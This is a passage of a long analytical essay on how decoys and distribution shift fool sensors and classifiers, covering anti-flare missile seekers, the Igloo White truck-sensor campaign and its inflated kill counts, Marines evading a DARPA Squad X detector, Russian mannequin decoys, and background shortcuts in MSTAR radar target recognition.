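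This happened because the seeker at first detected the flare and the jet as a single object. Since that object emitted ultraviolet, the seeker rejected the jet along with the flare. Glover and colleagues call this effect *masking*. The ordinary flares worked as camouflage rather than decoys, and five in quick succession raised the escape rate to 97%, compared with 72% for a single spectral flare.

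Masking can also affect a comparison of two infrared bands. If the engine and flare in the earlier calculation are equally bright at 4 micrometres and too close together for the seeker to separate, their combined ratio is about 2.4, so the seeker with a limit of 1 would reject both.

These results show how masking could happen but are weak evidence of how often it would. Glover and colleagues say their model overstates masking. Their software also simulated too little ultraviolet from the flare's cooling tail, so the seeker mistook the tail for an aircraft until they dimmed the simulated flare. They discarded a 97% escape rate from another trial after finding that the software had left out a limitation of the jet's warning system.

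Extra flares did not always help the jet. When it released two spectral flares one after the other, the seeker switched to the newer one, which was closer to the jet, and so kept the jet in view for longer. The team avoided this by releasing both flares together and delaying the ignition of one.

### Imaging seekers and trained networks

An imaging seeker has a grid of detectors instead of one, so it can record the shape of what it follows. At close range, its image shows an aircraft's fuselage, wings and separate engines, while an ordinary flare appears as a bright spot with a tail. Flare designers responded with decoys that scatter many small burning pieces to form a large warm cloud. In 2012, White expected imaging missiles to be the greatest challenge yet for decoys and thought aircraft might need to combine decoys with onboard jammers, which send false signals into the seeker.

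Shape is less useful at long range, where the aircraft's image covers only a few detectors. *CCDNet* (2026), a paper on finding small objects in infrared images for uses such as marine search, describes such targets as faint and blurred, with little texture. It names two major problems that trained networks have not solved: real targets that blend into the background, and other objects that resemble targets. These lead to false negatives and false positives, which the earliest seekers also produced.

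Researchers now train networks to tell aircraft from flares, mostly on simulated images. *Anti-Interference Recognition for Aerial Infrared Object Based on Convolutional Feature Inference Network* (2023) used images from simulated missiles approaching an aircraft from all directions as it released decoys. In a Chinese paper, Luo, Ruan and Li (2026) fused images from two infrared bands so that their network could use both shape and differences between the bands. The network averaged 81.8% accuracy on simulated images, 3.3% higher than YOLOv7, a general-purpose object detector.

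TechRadar's *China says new AI missile system can track US F-35s* describes a model small enough for a missile's computer. It reportedly recognised simulated heat signatures of the American F-22 and F-35 with over 90% accuracy, but nobody has shown that it works on real aircraft. The two accuracy figures come from different data, so they can't be used to tell which network is better.

Glover and colleagues noticed the fault in their simulated flare's tail because they knew the seeker's rule and could see that it was giving the wrong result. A network trained on the same images might learn to recognise flares by a tail that real flares do not have. It would score well on further simulated images, so its developers might not discover the mistake until they tested it on real ones.

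### Rejecting only the flares the designers had

Engineers can make a similar mistake without machine learning. *Personal account of USAF Cold War MiG squadron* (2012), a blog post relaying a story by the journalist Bill Sweetman, quotes a veteran of a secret programme in which Americans flew Soviet-made fighters. In 1987 the programme tested the AIM-9P, a version of the Sidewinder missile designed to reject flares. It ignored American flares and went straight for the target, but it followed Soviet ones. The veteran recalled that the Soviet flares were dirty and inconsistent, and differed from the American ones in burn time, intensity and separation.

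This is one person's recollection, without figures. If it is accurate, the designers found properties that distinguished aircraft from American flares and wrongly assumed that these would distinguish aircraft from all flares. Machine-learning researchers call such a difference between the conditions of development and those of use *distribution shift*. Because of it, the Soviet flares could work without imitating an aircraft any better than the American ones did.

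Jackman found a related effect in simulation. When the missile approached from directly behind, flares at a quarter of normal intensity protected the jet from the later two-band seeker better than full-strength flares did. Jackman had designed that seeker's check to defeat full-strength flares.

### The cost of imitation

When a seeker checks an additional property, a flare that passes for an aircraft generally becomes more expensive to build, though the increase depends on the property. Making a flare ignite more slowly is a fairly modest change, whereas matching an engine's balance of wavelengths means giving up brightness or finding new materials. White observes that each successful fix to the missile forces a new and usually more expensive countermeasure. Masking is an exception, because it works with ordinary flares and becomes possible only once the seeker has a check that rejects them.

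Much of the added burden comes from not knowing which kind of seeker is approaching. When White was writing, no system in service could identify the type of an incoming heat-seeking missile, so crews had to release several kinds of flare together and hope that one of them, or the combination, would work. They therefore had to carry more flares, and aircraft have little room for them.

Crews can also release flares before they detect a missile. In Jackman's simulations, flares released around the moment of launch worked against most of the seekers, including many with checks. But crews may not know when a launch is coming, so they would have to keep releasing flares for as long as they were in danger. Jackman estimated that a transport aircraft carrying 300 flares could protect itself this way for five minutes.

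During the Soviet war in Afghanistan, Afghan fighters at first used the Soviet SA-7b missile, which flares could easily defeat because it had no check against them. In 1986 the United States began to supply the fighters with Stinger missiles. White reports that heavy losses then forced Soviet aircraft to fly at night or at high altitude, where their bombing was less accurate. The Soviet Union also sped up its work on flares and fitted flare dispensers to its aircraft. It is unclear how much the Stinger's resistance to flares contributed to the losses, because the missile also differed from the SA-7b in other ways and some of the aircraft it hit may have had no flares to release.

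## Electronic sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Between 1967 and 1973 the United States ran a targeting system in Laos to find North Vietnamese trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths that carried soldiers and supplies through the jungle to the war in South Vietnam. The system's operators often saw neither the target nor the result of an attack, whereas somebody can usually see that an aircraft is still flying after a missile follows a flare.

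Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, began the project in September 1966, after a group of university scientists proposed a barrier of mines and sensors. He had lost confidence in the bombing of North Vietnam and wanted an alternative. The part that covered Laos, later named Igloo White, began operating in December 1967. According to the Air Force report *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968), the system's planners expected it to locate trucks quickly and reliably enough to direct immediate air strikes. The investment came to about two billion dollars, and running the system cost roughly another 200 million a year.

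### From a vibration to a bomb

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings along known or suspected roads. Acoustic sensors contained microphones, and many hung by their parachutes from the treetops. Seismic sensors, which detected vibration, buried themselves in the ground, leaving only an antenna that looked like weed stalks. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004) says the network had some 20,000 sensors. Far fewer worked at any one time, because the batteries ran down within weeks. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign, gives a maximum of about 700 working sensors in the 1969–70 dry season and more than 800 in the next.

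The signals were too weak to reach the control centre in Thailand directly, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. IBM computers at the centre stored the position of every sensor and collated the signals for analysts, who calculated a convoy's speed from the order and timing of the activations. In a hypothetical case, a convoy that activates sensors 300 metres apart at one-minute intervals is moving at 18 kilometres per hour and should reach a point 3 kilometres past the last sensor in ten minutes.

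In a procedure called Commando Bolt, fighter-bombers flew to such a point at the predicted time. They navigated by loran, which fixes an aircraft's position from the arrival times of radio signals, and then bombed the area. The crews did not need to see a truck, so they could attack through cloud and darkness. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the Air Force bombed a zone rather than a point because ground sensors could not locate each truck accurately.

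The prediction was wrong if the convoy turned off the road before the bombs fell. North Vietnamese engineers were building up to three kilometres of new road a day, and the Americans had not mapped all of it. Major General Alton Slay, who directed operations for the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had destroyed a single truck.

In the 1970–71 dry season, AC-130 gunships received credit for about 60% of the trucks reported hit. They found most of their targets with their own infrared detectors and television cameras rather than with the sensors on the ground.

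### False alarms

Wind, rain, thunder, earth tremors and animals, especially frogs, set off the seismic sensors. A later type of sensor responded to the electrical ignition of petrol engines, but also to lightning. In a 1971 test, 44 of these ignition detectors agreed with nearby acoustic or seismic sensors about 80% of the time. Because those sensors also made errors, the detectors' actual accuracy may have differed from 80%.

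Some of the voices that analysts heard came from radio interference rather than the jungle. Colonel Lee Burcham, who was in charge of targeting at the centre, recalled that analysts could hear airmen at a base in Thailand or the Saigon police.

Analysts had ways to screen out some of these errors. A convoy sets off the sensors in a string one after another, while thunder would tend to set off several at once. From late 1968 analysts could also switch on a microphone to find out what was shaking the ground. But even a sensor that detected trucks perfectly would not have shown whose they were. General Lucius Clay, who commanded the Pacific Air Forces, warned in 1972 that the sensors could not distinguish enemy traffic from friendly or neutral traffic.

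After the first dry-season campaign, the Seventh Air Force collected 159 responses to a questionnaire on the value of the sensors. Thirty-five percent of respondents called the centre's intelligence entirely accurate, and only 4% said it was wrong as much as half the time. The survey is weak evidence of accuracy, because the respondents included officers from the centre and few of the others could check what had set off a sensor.

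### Deceiving the sensors

The simplest countermeasure was to get rid of the sensors. Nalty reports, citing a North Vietnamese general, that soldiers believed they could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle than a bomber and the object seemed to fall more slowly than a bomb. They could then search the area and destroy the sensors or avoid them. The Americans had expected tampering, and Gatlin lists booby-trapped devices among the equipment meant to discourage it. In a recording the Air Force later played to a Senate committee, a work crew chopped down a tree to reach a sensor in its branches, and the tree apparently fell on them.

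Prisoners and defectors said that the North Vietnamese had also tried to hide trucks from the ignition detectors on gunships by shielding the engines with metal foil. Some of the newer trucks had diesel engines, which have no electrical ignition for the detectors to pick up.

The evidence for decoys that imitated trucks is thinner. Nalty suggests only that soldiers could have deceived the sensors "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises". The Air & Space Forces Association reports that soldiers herded animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine from branches, but gives no source for either story. Animals could plausibly have set off a seismic sensor. Urine makes no sound and does not shake the ground, so it could have fooled only the "people sniffer", a less common chemical sensor.

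### Deceiving the scorekeeper

Other tricks misled the Americans about whether an attack had worked. The North Vietnamese put cans of fuel inside wrecked trucks. When gunfire ignited the fuel, the blaze blinded the aircraft's infrared sensors and looked like a burning truck. They also built dummy trucks from rocks and logs, and left charred wrecks by the roadside to draw attention away from damaged but repairable trucks.

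The fuel-can deception exploited the Air Force's rules for counting destroyed trucks. In the first campaign, a truck counted as destroyed if a 20-millimetre shell hit and stopped it. By November 1971, it had to explode or catch fire. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, trusted his unit's claims because "if the thing didn't blow or burn", it was not a kill. The stricter rule excluded many doubtful claims, but a truck that was already wrecked could still meet it by burning if there was a can of fuel inside.

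The counting procedure was in effect a second classifier, which used a fire or an explosion as a proxy for a destroyed truck. Suppose that gunships destroy 20 real trucks in a week and set fire to 10 wrecks containing fuel, so that the count is 30. If the North Vietnamese then put out four times as many wrecks and the gunships burn 40 of them, the count rises to 60, although the gunships still destroy only 20 real trucks. A decoy that fools only the sensor wastes bombs, but the attacker may notice that nothing burned. If the decoy also burns, the attacker counts it as a destroyed truck and has no reason to change tactics.

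No one knows how much such decoys added to the American totals, which could have been too high even without them. One special operations commander suspected that the airborne controllers who directed strikes were telling their superiors what they wanted to hear, a risk whenever a number becomes a goal (Goodhart's law).

### The dispute over the truck count

The Seventh Air Force reported about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that the latest figure greatly exceeded the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. They added that most officials discounted the claims by about 30%. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that discounted pilots' claims by 75%. These discounts would reduce the 1970–71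 total to about 14,000 and 5,000 trucks, respectively.

A total larger than the enemy's whole fleet is suspicious but not impossible. The embassy estimated the number of trucks at a single moment, while the claims built up over months as new trucks arrived. Mechanics could also repair a damaged truck, and another crew might then hit it and claim it again. Roughly half of the trucks in the 1970–71 total were listed only as damaged.

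The Air Force historian Eduard Mark defended the Air Force's claims about how many trucks it had destroyed in Laos by comparing them with North Vietnam's truck imports. The Air & Space Forces Association quotes him as finding "a rough correspondence" between the two numbers. Mark thought this showed no gross discrepancy that would discredit the claims, but did not prove them.

Nalty's figures support this better for the first season than for the third. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970, while the Air Force claimed to have destroyed 4,356 in the 1968–69 campaign and close to 10,000 in 1970–71. Imports are an imperfect check on these claims, because trucks wear out and an army preparing to attack needs more of them. North Vietnam ordered many more trucks in 1971, which Nalty attributes more to the invasion planned for the following year than to past losses.

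Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon research official, looked for evidence that did not come from the aircrews. He calculated that their claims implied at least six wrecks for every kilometre of road and trail, but no photographs showed wreckage on that scale. North Vietnam was also building pipelines to fuel its convoys, which would have been a poor investment if the convoys were not getting through. Sullivan still believed the campaign was hurting the enemy, but by temporarily disabling trucks rather than destroying them.

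### Checking the score against itself

The Air Force tried to verify its claims. In the 1969–70 dry season, two reconnaissance jets photographed stretches of road at dawn after crews had reported hitting trucks there. In the first six weeks, the photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. The Air Force did not lower its total, because the crews might have given the wrong location, or the North Vietnamese might have dragged the wrecks away before the jets arrived. Either explanation could be true, but accepting them meant that an empty road could never count against a claim. Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Negus, a gunship pilot, reasoned in the same way. The big fires at night convinced him that he was hitting real trucks, and when photographs the next day showed nothing, he concluded that the enemy had removed the wrecks.

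The figures for supplies contained a plainer error. Analysts assigned a weight of lost cargo to each destroyed truck, fire and secondary explosion, meaning one set off by the bombs. In 1971 planners added up the results of the previous four campaigns:

| Supplies | Tons |
|---|---|
| Entered southern Laos | 135,360 |
| Reached South Vietnam or Cambodia | 15,290 |
| Used by the people running and defending the trail | 53,304 |
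| Destroyed by air attack | 99,494 |

The last three figures add up to 168,088 tons, about 32,700 more than had entered. The planners kept the figures for supplies entering and leaving, which came from sensor counts of trucks, and removed the excess by cutting the figure for destroyed supplies by more than a third.

The new figure closely matched one from the surveillance centre, which had used a different method. The centre counted the trucks entering and leaving each of six zones, subtracted those reported destroyed and assumed the rest had unloaded. But both estimates relied on the same sensors and the same kind of strike report, so they could agree and still be wrong if the sensors missed a road or the crews mistook burning wrecks for trucks.

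The CIA wanted to judge the campaign by the fighting in South Vietnam instead. That measure did not depend on the sensors, but it was ambiguous. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, took the quiet spring of 1971 as conclusive proof that the bombing had worked, but a Defense Department review could not tell whether the North Vietnamese were short of supplies or waiting for the Americans to leave.

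From the two matching estimates, the planners concluded that the enemy had enough stocks for only about a month of sustained combat. They did not expect its main forces to attack much more often while American troops were withdrawing. At the end of March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South, and some of its tanks had come the whole length of the trail undetected. The bombing may still have had an effect. Herman Gilster, a former Air Force analyst, later suggested that North Vietnam might have attacked when it did because its stocks were running down.

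The same problem arose in a project called Island Tree, in which B-52s bombed suspected camps and routes of soldiers moving down the trail. After each raid, analysts in Thailand listened through the microphones and counted secondary explosions as a sign of success. Even real secondary explosions would have indicated stored ammunition rather than soldiers. Slay was not convinced that the explosions were secondary, and thought the microphones might be picking up delayed-action American bombs. If so, the analysts were counting those bombs as damage to the enemy, much as U-boat crews had counted torpedoes that exploded too early as hits. Admiral John McCain, the American commander in the Pacific, thought that only ground patrols could find out what the bombs had done, but the trail's defences were too strong for patrols to get through.

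## Detecting people: a test with US Marines and the dummy soldiers of 2026

During the bombing of the Ho Chi Minh Trail, American analysts had no sensor that could reliably detect soldiers on foot. About half a century later, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to detect people with machine learning. Its Squad X programme gave infantry squads robots and drones to scout around them, partly to warn of anyone approaching.

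People are harder to recognise than vehicles because they change shape. Phil Root, the Army officer who managed Squad X, told Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, that a tank looks like a tank even when it is moving, while a person walking looks different from a person standing. Scharre included Root's account of an early test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*.

### Eight Marines and a robot

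Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from the book. A squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to supply it with training data. On the seventh day, the robot stood in the middle of a roundabout, and any Marine who could touch it without being detected would win the game. Eight Marines tried, and the system detected none of them.

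In the detection test, two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, and another two hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole time. One stripped a fir tree and walked behind its branches. Root recalled that the man's smile was about all anyone could see of him, according to an excerpt in HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*.

The story rests on what one man recalled some years later, though DARPA partly confirmed it. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the book appeared to describe an early prototype test, and that in the next experiment the team detected people better than expected in a much harder environment (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023). The spokesperson gave no figures for either experiment. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes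 later field tests and lists cameras and ground radar among the sensors, but gives no error rates.

The date is also uncertain. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the programme's second phase in September 2016, according to DSIAC's *DARPA Goes to Next Phase of Squad-X* (2016), and DARPA announced the first field test of the more mature equipment in November 2018. The Marines' game probably took place between those dates. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023, let alone later.

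Without error rates, nobody can compare the eight Marines with people who approached normally. If the system missed half of the people who simply walked up to it, eight independent approaches would all succeed about once in 256 tries. Two of the Marines shared a box, so their approaches were not fully independent, but the tricks probably made a difference unless the system was very poor.

### Distribution shift

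Scharre attributes the failure to distribution shift between training and use. Such a shift may also explain why an American missile that ignored American flares followed Soviet ones. If every person in the training examples is walking, the rules "accept people" and "accept upright, walking shapes" produce the same loss. They would classify a somersaulting Marine differently, but no example shows one, so nothing in the data favors the intended rule. Testing the system on more images from the same six days would not reveal the problem.

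Nobody has published an analysis of what the Squad X system had learned. It may have responded to height, the rhythm of walking or something else that all the Marines had in common that week. The two Marines who somersaulted were in full view, so the system's failure to detect them suggests that it relied on a feature of this kind.

The box and the tree instead worked by hiding the person. Training on more poses would not help a detector find someone under a box, because the only evidence left is a box that moves by itself. A detector could learn to flag moving boxes as people, but it would then also flag one blowing down the street. Partial hiding also makes people harder to detect, even when nobody intends to deceive. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars, found that they performed worse when a low, wide obstacle such as a parked car left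 only the head and upper body visible.

In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) ran a controlled version of what may have happened to Squad X. They used a laser scanner, a colour camera and a thermal camera to record people standing, walking, sitting and lying down. They then trained ten detectors twice, once with all four poses and once without anyone lying down. The table shows the average precision of three detectors, with the result from training on all four poses first.

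| Detector and its sensors | All poses | Walking | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (laser) | 53.4% → 49.4% | 62.5% → 62.6% | 23.8% → 0.1% |
| BEVFusion (laser, colour) | 60.5% → 54.8% | 62.6% → 71.0% | 22.3% → 0.2% |
| PaintFusion (laser, colour, thermal) | 65.4% → 62.4% | 68.0% → 69.3% | 18.4% → 0.2% |

None of the ten detectors scored above 0.3% on people lying down after the second training. The test images came from the same recordings as the training images, so the places and sensors had not changed. A person lying down is about as warm as a person standing up, so the thermal camera still recorded useful evidence, but the detectors had not learned to use it. Developers who looked only at the overall score would have seen a respectable result. People lying down were hard to detect even with full training, when the best detector reached only 24%.

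A pose can also be present in the training data but rare. If 2% of the people in a test set are kneeling or bending, a detector that misses all of them can still find 98% of people. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, found a similar share of these poses in a dataset for robots on construction sites. Their software discarded images when it could not locate a person's joints with confidence, which probably happened more often with people who were crouching. A filter meant to improve the labels may have made such poses even rarer in the data.

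Agarwal and colleagues also simulated 200 construction scenes and changed only the workers' poses. A detector trained on photographs of construction sites found 54.6% of the standing figures, but about 17 percentage points fewer when the same figures took up working poses. The smaller size of crouching figures in the image explained only part of this gap. In a subset of less crowded scenes, the gap was 29 points, and shrinking the standing figures to the height of the working figures reduced it only to 18.

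A training set dominated by one pose does not always produce such a narrow rule. Ono (2025) notes in *HitoMi-Cam* that about 85% of the people in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, are upright. Yet in Ono's tests, the larger networks trained on COCO scored about 97% on video of the author in extreme postures on a swing. COCO is large and varied enough that the remaining 15% includes many people in other positions, whereas the Squad X data came from one squad over six days.

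Drones film people from above, while most photographs of people are taken from near eye level. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) reports that a standard detector found 43% and 26% of pedestrians in two views from above, and 9% in a sample of six images from almost directly overhead. An experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles had a similar problem, according to Fudzilla's *AI is rubbish at killing people* (2021). Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was right about 25% of the time after a switch from a slanting view of one missile to a nearly vertical view of several. The angle may not have been the only cause, because the number of missiles had also changed.

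Root concluded from Squad X that the armed forces should train their systems on military data instead of relying on whatever images companies could obtain. In AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons*, he describes an experiment in which detectors on drones looked for Marines in various camouflage uniforms, which sometimes hid them. Such images would be expensive for every vendor to recreate. But the six days of walking had also produced military data, with real Marines in front of the real sensor, and that data included no one trying to get past it. Engineers could add somersaults to the next training set, but the next squad could then try something else.

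### Mannequins beside the road

In November 2026 Russian forces appeared to be trying the opposite deception, displaying fake soldiers. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026), based on footage from the Telegram channel Exilenova+, describes mannequins in military gear along roads in occupied Ukraine. The mannequins imitated mobile fire teams, small groups of soldiers who shoot down drones. Russia had deployed real teams to protect its supply routes, and Ukrainian drones had begun to attack the teams as well as the trucks. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) adds that some mannequins stood with machine guns pointed at the sky and with broken-down cars.

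The idea that the mannequins were meant to deceive machines is an inference. Analysts at Exilenova+ called them "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. A pro-war Russian channel, Voenny Osvedomitel, said the mock-ups were meant to distract Ukrainian kamikaze drones. This confirms that the mannequins were aimed at drones, but not that the drones used machine vision, since human pilots steer many of them. DonPress added the claim about machine vision, qualified with "probably".

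Other explanations are possible. DonPress suggests that Russia was short of soldiers, and that units may have sent their commanders photographs of the mannequins as proof that the roads were guarded. Geekweek Interia's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* (2026) notes that similar mannequins were reported in 2024, and that they can also make Ukrainian reconnaissance overestimate troop numbers in an area. A fake fire team might even lead a drone pilot to avoid the road.

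No measurement of the mannequins' effect on drones is known. The reports do not give the number of drones that hit mannequins, the number that ignored them, or how the drones were guided. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recommends deceiving automated classifiers but writes that their response to deception is a proposal, "not an observed result". Maurin founded a company that develops decoys and so has a commercial reason to claim more.

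The Marines were false negatives, while a mannequin mistaken for a soldier would be a false positive. Reducing false negatives can increase false positives. Ono built a detector that ignores posture and relies on the way clothing fibres reflect light. In a simulated disaster, it scored 93.5% on unworn clothes lying on the ground, against 53.8% for the best of the ordinary networks. Such a detector might help a rescue team, because clothes may lead it to a survivor, but a weapon using the same rule would classify a mannequin in uniform as a person.

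### What a person watching the feed would notice

Scharre wrote that a human would easily have seen through the Marines' tricks. That is hard to dispute in the case of the somersaults. The box and the tree might fool someone who glanced at a single still image, but probably not someone who watched them cross a road. However, Root's colleagues knew that the Marines were coming and could hear the giggling, which a silent camera feed would not carry.

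People also need time to make sense of an unusual view. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and networks pictures of rotated objects and asked them to choose between two names. People given unlimited time were right on 98.9% of the pictures, compared with 70.1% for the best of five image-recognition networks. When people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy fell to about the networks' level. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, because another network had already misidentified nearly half of the rotated pictures, but people also did better on the rest. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 97.7%, so even then not every trained system had this weakness.

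The mannequins would be harder for a person to recognise as fakes. A figure in uniform beside a machine gun looks much like a real sentry, and sentries often stand still. The pilot of a fast drone may have only a grainy picture and a few seconds to decide. Someone who watched for longer might notice that the figures never moved, and a thermal camera might show that they were no warmer than the ground. A detector that classifies each colour image separately could use neither clue.

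Clothing printed with a pattern computed to defeat a network is an example of the reverse, since a person would see the wearer at once. So are the bold stripes on Russian trucks that Chapple describes in *Zebra Trucks*, at least at close range. When a trick fools only the machine, the image still contains enough information to identify the target, and the fault lies in the machine's rule. If a mannequin fooled both a drone's detector and its pilot, the image may not have shown whether the soldier was real, in which case better training on the same kind of image would not have helped.

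## Radar images: recognising the vehicle or the ground around it

In a well-known story in artificial intelligence, an army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted its photographs perfectly, including some that the researchers had kept back for testing, but did no better than chance on a new set. Eventually someone noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without tanks on a sunny day, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

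The neural network tank experiment probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, collects versions of the story that disagree about the decade, the army, the kind of tank, the number of photographs and whether the network had learned to recognise the clouds, the shadows or the way a laboratory had developed the film instead of the tanks. None leads back to a report of the experiment. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart called the story a legend when they told it in 1992, but Hubert left out the word "legend" when he repeated the story in a book the same year.

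Branwen's best guess is that the story grew out of a comment at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks. He told the speaker that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day, and that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Fredkin did not say that anyone had confirmed this. Branwen suspects that the talk described work at the Philco-Ford company, where Laveen Kanal and a colleague worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs. Their group used a processing step that removed overall brightness, so their system may not have been capable of the mistake. The Army then classified the project's final reports, so there was no published account to check the rumour against.

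Another popular example is a real network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, but its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice the flaw. Branwen doubts that accidental failures of this kind are common or serious in practice, and advises writers to use real examples. Several research groups have measured one in radar recognition.

The general name for this problem is a *shortcut*, a learned rule that scores well on the training and test data by using a feature unrelated to the target. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, by Mousa Shaya of Arizona State University, takes the idea from a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, which describes how networks use the easiest available cue even when it is not the intended one. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that shortcuts are common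 across machine-learning benchmarks, and that a model can have high average accuracy but do very badly on particular groups of cases.

### Ten vehicles on grass

An antenna small enough for an aircraft has a wide beam, so on its own it cannot separate two distant objects that are side by side. SAR solves this by combining the strength and timing of echoes from many points along the flight path, as if a single antenna as long as that stretch of the path had received them. Analysts can then discard the timing and keep a greyscale image of echo strength, as *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) explains.

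A vehicle appears in a radar image as bright echoes with a dark shadow behind them, where the vehicle blocked the pulses. The surrounding clutter has a speckled texture that varies with the vegetation. All three regions change with the *depression angle*, which is the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies on recognising vehicles in radar images still rely on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection that DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition MultiCategory SAR Image Classification* (2024) lists its ten vehicle types as two tanks, four armoured vehicles, a truck, an anti-aircraft unit, a bulldozer and a howitzer. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression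 angle of 17 degrees and then identifies the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Recent networks get about 99% right.

The vehicles stood on flat grassland, and most of the public images come from the same location, but the grass was not the same for every vehicle. *SAR image classification based on CNN in real and simulation datasets* (2018) notes that images of the same kind of vehicle have very similar backgrounds. If each vehicle stayed on its own patch of ground while the aircraft circled, a classifier could identify the vehicle from the patch in both the training and test images. Nobody outside the programme can check whether the vehicles stayed in place, because the relevant details of the collection are not public.

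Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found one measurable sign of the difference when they divided the average brightness of each vehicle by that of the clutter around it. This ratio differed between vehicle types, but for each type it was about the same in the training and test images. They suggest that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affected the clutter.

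Researchers have known about the problem for more than twenty years. Shaya, Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting background clutter that the training and test images shared. They warned against assuming that the methods would do as well in real conditions. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf repeated the warning in a 2020 survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, noting that methods could achieve high recognition rates with the target absent from the scene. MSTAR remained the standard benchmark despite these warnings.

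### Hiding the vehicle

Shaya's experiments test how well a modern network can do without seeing the vehicle at all. Each image is 128 pixels wide and 128 high. Shaya prepared four versions of it:

- the full image;
- the background only, with a square around the vehicle set to zero;
- the target only, with everything outside the square set to zero;
- the mask position only, which is a map of the pixels that the square would hide, with no radar data.

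The square was the same size for every vehicle in a test, so its size could not reveal the vehicle's type. The mask-position version checks whether the vehicle's position in the image reveals it. This check is unnecessary for MSTAR because its vehicles are all in the centre.

For each version, Shaya trained a separate ConvNeXt-Small network that had already learned from ordinary photographs. Shaya repeated each training run with three random seeds and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance. The table also includes ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection by Liu and colleagues with 40 types of civilian vehicle.

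| Test | Full image | Background only | Target only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | – | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

For the MSTAR background score, Shaya removed the central 96 by 96 pixels of each image, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the missing vehicle almost three times out of four. Removing a smaller square, 64 pixels wide, gave nearly the same result, 74.9%, so the useful information was spread across the clutter and not confined to the pixels next to the vehicle. A small network that had not been trained on photographs scored 61.8% from the same 16-pixel frame, so the effect does not depend on a large, pretrained network.

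The target-only column seems to support the benchmark, because if the vehicle is enough for 98.5%, the background may be harmless. The square in that test was 64 pixels wide and included some of the ground around the vehicle, but Heiligers and Huizing, whose 2018 study Shaya cites, cut the vehicle out along its outline and still obtained 97.2%.

This shows that a network can score highly using the vehicle alone, but not that it needs the vehicle to do so. In MSTAR, the vehicle and the grass around it nearly always indicate the same label, so the benchmark would need images of familiar vehicles on unfamiliar ground to show which one a network relies on.

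### What a network uses when it can see everything

Shaya's background-only network was given images without the vehicle, so its score measures how much the ground can reveal, but not how much a network uses the ground when the vehicle is also visible. To measure that, researchers have to take a network trained on full images and test it on altered ones.

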